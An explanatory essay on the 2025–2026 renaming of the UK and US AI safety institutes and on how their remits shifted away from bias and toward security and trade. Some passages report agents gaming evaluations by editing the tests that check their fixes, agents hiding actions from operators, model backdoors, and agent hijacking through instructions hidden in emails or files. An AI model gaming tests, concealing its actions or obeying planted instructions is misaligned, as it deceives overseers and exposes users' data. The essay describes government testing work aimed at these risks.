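In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. British ministers said their institute would not focus on bias, and the Trump administration told the American institute to assess Chinese AI and help resist foreign regulation. Both governments kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks that had dominated the institutes' published work.

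### The January order and the Paris summit

The American change began with Executive Order 14179, in which Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The text in the Federal Register sets out a policy of AI dominance to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", and includes the word "safe" only where it cites the title of Biden's order. Trump named one fault that AI systems should be free from, "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but defined neither term. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

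In February, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, which followed the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the closing statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). China signed, as it had at Bletchley, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not.

The statement has more in common with the International AI Safety Report's list of systemic risks than with the Bletchley agenda. The signatories wanted to reduce digital divides, avoid market concentration, learn more about AI's effects on jobs and make AI environmentally sustainable. They praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

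Those omissions support the British explanation for not signing. A government spokesperson said the statement did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" or give enough practical clarity on global governance, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in the statement. But the government said it agreed with much of the text, and its complaint was mainly about what the text left out. Downing Street denied that it was following the US.

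The Law Gazette noted that the US government declined to explain its refusal. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* relays reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Those reports are consistent with Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

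Vance promised that American AI would stay free from ideological bias and not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He supported stopping predators from reaching children online but opposed keeping adults from opinions that a government considers misinformation. He also said that AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who feared it would had missed the point.

### The AI Security Institute

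Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team would study, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

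"Security" here means protecting people from those who would use AI against them, whereas the founding paper used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers.

Most of the new remit covers harms that a criminal or a hostile state intends. The list of crimes also shows that ministers did not choose harms by size alone, since it includes fraud while the remit excludes bias, and a fraudster who cheats one pensioner does far less damage than a biased model that thousands of employers use. Of the people in Harris's London speech, the woman whose partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs would probably come within the criminal misuse team's field, but the man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm would not.

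Kyle gave several reasons for the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also argued that its staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He linked security to growth, saying that businesses will only use technologies they trust. Jake Sullivan had made almost the same argument about safety when he presented Biden's Memorandum.

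The argument about scientists and politicians is only partly convincing. Deciding which differences between groups are unfair is partly a moral judgement, as the earlier example of the benefits program shows. But staff can report how often a model ranks women's CVs below identical ones from men without deciding how large a gap the law should allow. They already do this with weapons, reporting how much a model could help a chemist and leaving ministers to decide how much help is too much.

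Kyle also claimed that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. These claims fit the main published tests, which don't include bias, but not the founding paper, which listed societal impacts among the first testing priorities. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, noted that the institute had also invited grant applications on societal subjects, including bias in AI used by transport and emergency services.

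The institute continued some of its societal work under the new name, publishing its large studies of persuasion and of voters' use of chatbots in late 2025. Meyer was therefore too quick to conclude in February that it was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". Fortune (2025) reported that the government had explicitly excluded disinformation as well as bias, but the press release does not mention disinformation. Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which could cover a foreign propaganda campaign.

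| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Ministers' statements, February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | First testing priorities | Main examples | Kept |
| Fraud | At most part of cybercrime | Named | More prominent |
| Sexual images of children | Not a first testing priority | Task for the criminal misuse team | Added |
| Bias and discrimination | Test as a societal impact | Left to others in the department | Dropped |
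| Disinformation | Both misuse and societal impact | Not named | Unclear |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Societal impacts | Not named | Unclear |
| Loss of control | Testing priority | In Kyle's speech and letter | Kept |

Birtwistle told Meyer that the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", although the government had promised to tackle them through the institute. He asked whether there was still a plan to deal with them elsewhere. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) partly addressed this question in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance, meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly, and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing solutions to bias and discrimination.

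The British government gave a similar reply before Bletchley, with the same weakness. A prize or grant may produce a less biased hiring program, but it doesn't give anyone early access to the next frontier model or the job of checking it for bias. The institute had early access, but checking for bias was no longer part of its remit.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was worried about security rather than bias. The UK institute planned to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and AI companies were announcing plans to bring frontier models into national security work. Khlaaf (2025) warned that these models have security weaknesses and that an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear them for defence use before they were ready, and she wanted independent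 evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

The second part of her warning clearly referred to an agreement with Anthropic that the government announced in the press release about the renaming. The agreement was to explore using Anthropic's Claude models, which the institute tests, in public services. A separate unit negotiated it, but that unit belonged to the same department as the institute, so an official who found a serious fault in Claude would have embarrassed a partner of her own minister. There is no evidence that this affected a test result.

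Kyle also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Earlier in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of how sudden and unpredictable innovation can be. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the institute can test it without asking permission, so the instruction made the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill for testing after release. Kyle said that the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies.

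### From safety institute to CAISI

The US institute's future was uncertain for several months. In February 2025 it faced the threat of severe staff cuts. Fortune wrote that gutting the institute would not fit the stated views of the new Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, who at his confirmation hearing had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI.

Before the institute was renamed, NIST sent new guidance to the scientists who worked with it, according to Smith (2025) in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, which cites reporting by *Wired*. The guidance removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of these scientists and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Much of that phrase comes from Trump's January order. Researchers hoping for future work with NIST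 would have had good reason to describe their projects in other terms, although removing "AI safety" from a list of skills did not ban its use.

Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd, because the institute had only run voluntary tests and written voluntary guidance. The law firm Steptoe has pointed out that CAISI can't issue regulations either.

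The list of tasks below Lutnick's remarks is much less dramatic. Much of it repeats the Memorandum of October 2024:

| Task | Under Biden's Memorandum | Under the Commerce statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be companies' main contact for testing | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Run voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Test system autonomy | Yes | Not named | Dropped from the list |
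| Test for bias and discrimination | "As appropriate" | Not named | Dropped |
| Write guidance on harassment and impersonation | Yes | Not named | Dropped |
| Assess adversaries' AI and international competition | Not a main task | Yes | Added |
| Guard against foreign regulation of American technology | No | Yes | Added |

The new work on foreign systems concerns both rivalry and risk. CAISI has to compare the abilities of American and adversary AI, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' products. One possible flaw is a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets somebody trigger behaviour the user doesn't expect. If an American hospital used a foreign model with a backdoor, someone abroad could use it to hurt patients. Biden's definition of AI safety would cover that harm as malicious use, so the Trump administration gave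 the institute a new task without adding a new kind of harm. Tracking the adoption of foreign systems is harder to connect with safety in any sense governments used before 2025.

CAISI's duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments could conflict with its testing. If CAISI found that an American model could help someone attack a power grid, a European regulator might cite the finding to support a rule on such models. CAISI officials might then have to argue against a rule based on their own evidence. They could still test honestly, but they would have a reason to be careful about what they published.

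In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the renaming a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a change of national priorities, from reducing long-term risks and holding developers publicly accountable to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie is right about the weapons tests, which the two administrations describe in nearly the same terms. The government did now want other things from the institute, as Carvao argues, but he overstates the change, because the first aim of Biden's Memorandum was to keep the United States ahead in AI.

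### Ideological bias and Chinese models

In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The administration may have meant the companion document on generative AI that Biden had ordered, or it may not have checked the framework's text. As of March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

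On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed an executive order on what he called "woke AI". According to Michigan Public (2025), it bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, which the order associates with diversity programmes, critical race theory and "transgenderism". The order calls these "an existential threat to reliable AI". In 2023, Harris had used the word "existential" for harms to individuals.

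Harris and Trump both objected to biased AI, but they meant different faults, and a model could easily have one without the other. Harris was concerned with systems that treat people worse because of who they are, while Trump was mainly concerned with what chatbots tell their users about political subjects.

Correcting one fault might even look like committing the other. Suppose a developer finds that its model ranks women's CVs too low and retrains it until the scores are equal. A civil rights lawyer would call this removing a bias. An official enforcing the January order might call it an "engineered social agenda", and because Trump did not define the phrase, the developer couldn't be sure whether it applied. A cautious company that sells to the government might decide not to check its models for such bias.

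Under the plan, CAISI was to study frontier models from China for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate. Federal purchasing rules covered political content in American models instead.

An institute can test for censorship fairly simply, for example by asking a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 and recording whether it answers, refuses or changes the subject. Talking points are harder to judge because some are largely true, such as Chinese officials' frequent statement that their country has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. A test that counted every agreement with Beijing would penalise accurate answers, so CAISI's staff have to decide which claims are false or misleading. Kyle thought scientists should not make that kind of judgement about bias.

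The US government had therefore brought back one of the societal harms of 2023 as a national security concern. Disinformation was on the UK institute's original list, and CAISI looks for a related harm in models from foreign adversaries. An American model that invents a story about an election can do much the same damage, but neither the Commerce statement nor the plan's instruction on Chinese models directs CAISI to check for this.

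### Loss of control under the new remits

The British press release doesn't mention loss of control, and Meyer inferred that the institute no longer seemed to be working on AI "running amok". Kyle's speech the same day contradicts that inference. He said the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". In less guarded terms than Donelan had used in 2023, he also warned that losing control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence, would be "catastrophic" and must be avoided "at all costs".

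Kyle repeated the point more mildly in his letter to Onwurah. He wrote, citing the International AI Safety Report, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The speech and the letter didn't reserve any staff or money for the subject, but they show that ministers had excluded bias and not this.

The British institute's new remit also includes loss of control, so it isn't limited to threats from criminals. A system could escape its overseers without anyone intending harm. Ministers could still call this a security matter because it would threaten the whole country, and perhaps because the tests for it overlap with those for hacking.

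The American position is less clear. In the June statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" must cover abilities that a test can demonstrate as well as harms that have already happened, because the examples include biosecurity, and nobody was publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with a model's help. An agent's ability to hide its actions from its operators meets that standard, and "such as" allows for risks that aren't listed. The statement can therefore cover loss of control, although "demonstrable" sounds like a way of excluding it as speculation.

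Other parts of the American government continued to address AI safety under different names. Americans for Responsible Innovation highlighted the White House action plan's call for investment in AI interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary from the research group LawAI, lists the section on testing frontier models for national security risks first among the plan's promising parts. The plan states that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", so officials were not limited to dangers that already existed.

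CAISI's later work supports the same conclusion. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March 2026 that CAISI had published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might instead change the test that checks the repair, which its overseers don't want and may not notice. CAISI had also asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to "constrain and monitor" what they can access, and had received about 400 replies.

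NIST classes all of this as work on securing and measuring AI agents. The four kinds of evaluation it described in March cover general abilities, weapons and cyberattacks, Chinese models, and attacks on agents. None specifically tests whether a model would deceive its operators or copy itself. The British government continued to name loss of control as a danger, while the US government studied some of the factors that could contribute to it without using the term.

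### The institutes in 2026

By the spring of 2026, CAISI's stated focus had moved further towards trade. NIST listed five areas: helping AI spread through the American economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the last two resemble what the institute did in 2024, and the last is what "AI security" used to mean. CAISI also planned workshops on why hospitals, banks and schools were slow to adopt AI, and expected the workshops to produce ideas for evaluations that would "lower barriers".

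The testing nevertheless continued, and some of it had begun under the old name. In January 2025 the institute published its first experiments on agent hijacking. An attacker hides an instruction in an email or file, and an AI agent reading it for its owner carries it out, perhaps by sending the attacker private documents. Staff built a copy of an office software suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, so they could attack agents without endangering anyone's data.

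CAISI later automated the attacks. Its system searches for instructions that work, keeps and varies the most successful ones, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. This is a better test than a fixed list of attacks, because a developer can train a model to resist the list, while a real attacker keeps adapting. NIST reported that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than leading American ones. That may well be right, but CAISI must also promote American AI, so the result would be more credible if outsiders reproduced it. CAISI published its improved code for the hijacking tests, which gives them some means of doing so.

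NIST lists one of CAISI's reports on DeepSeek as "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI also had agreements with three frontier developers that gave it access to models before and after release. The agreements waived the companies' terms of service so that staff could try to break the safeguards, and the companies received the results in confidence. The UK institute was still among CAISI's partners after both institutes had been renamed.

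In May 2026, NIST removed "safety" from another name when it renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations, the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop saw this as part of the trend away from safety, but also noted that NIST had published so little about the old consortium that outsiders could not tell what it had been doing. The new name is therefore weak evidence that the work changed.

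The consortium's task groups cover more than its name suggests. NIST announced six, including a restarted group on chemical and biological security and one supporting ARIA, the programme on AI's effects in realistic use. Another, on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", will work with a research agency of the intelligence services to look for solutions to misinformation and leaks of sensitive information. NIST was setting up this group ten months after the White House told it to delete references to misinformation. The group's purpose is to let intelligence analysts rely on language models, and any administration would want to prevent false answers from misleading them.

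By late October 2026, NIST had replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in much of its invitation to join the consortium. NIST now seeks measurements that will "promote the development of super intelligence" and asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Governance". The phrase seems to be a new label for AI in general, since tasks such as documenting data and testing systems look familiar. But it could confuse readers, because researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than people, the systems that most worry people who fear losing control of AI.

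In Britain, the institute has moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across departments. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The institute also develops and tests ways of reducing those risks. The mission statement mentions no specific harm and, apart from the institute's name, uses neither "safety" nor "security". Ministers could therefore return bias to the institute's remit without rewriting the statement.
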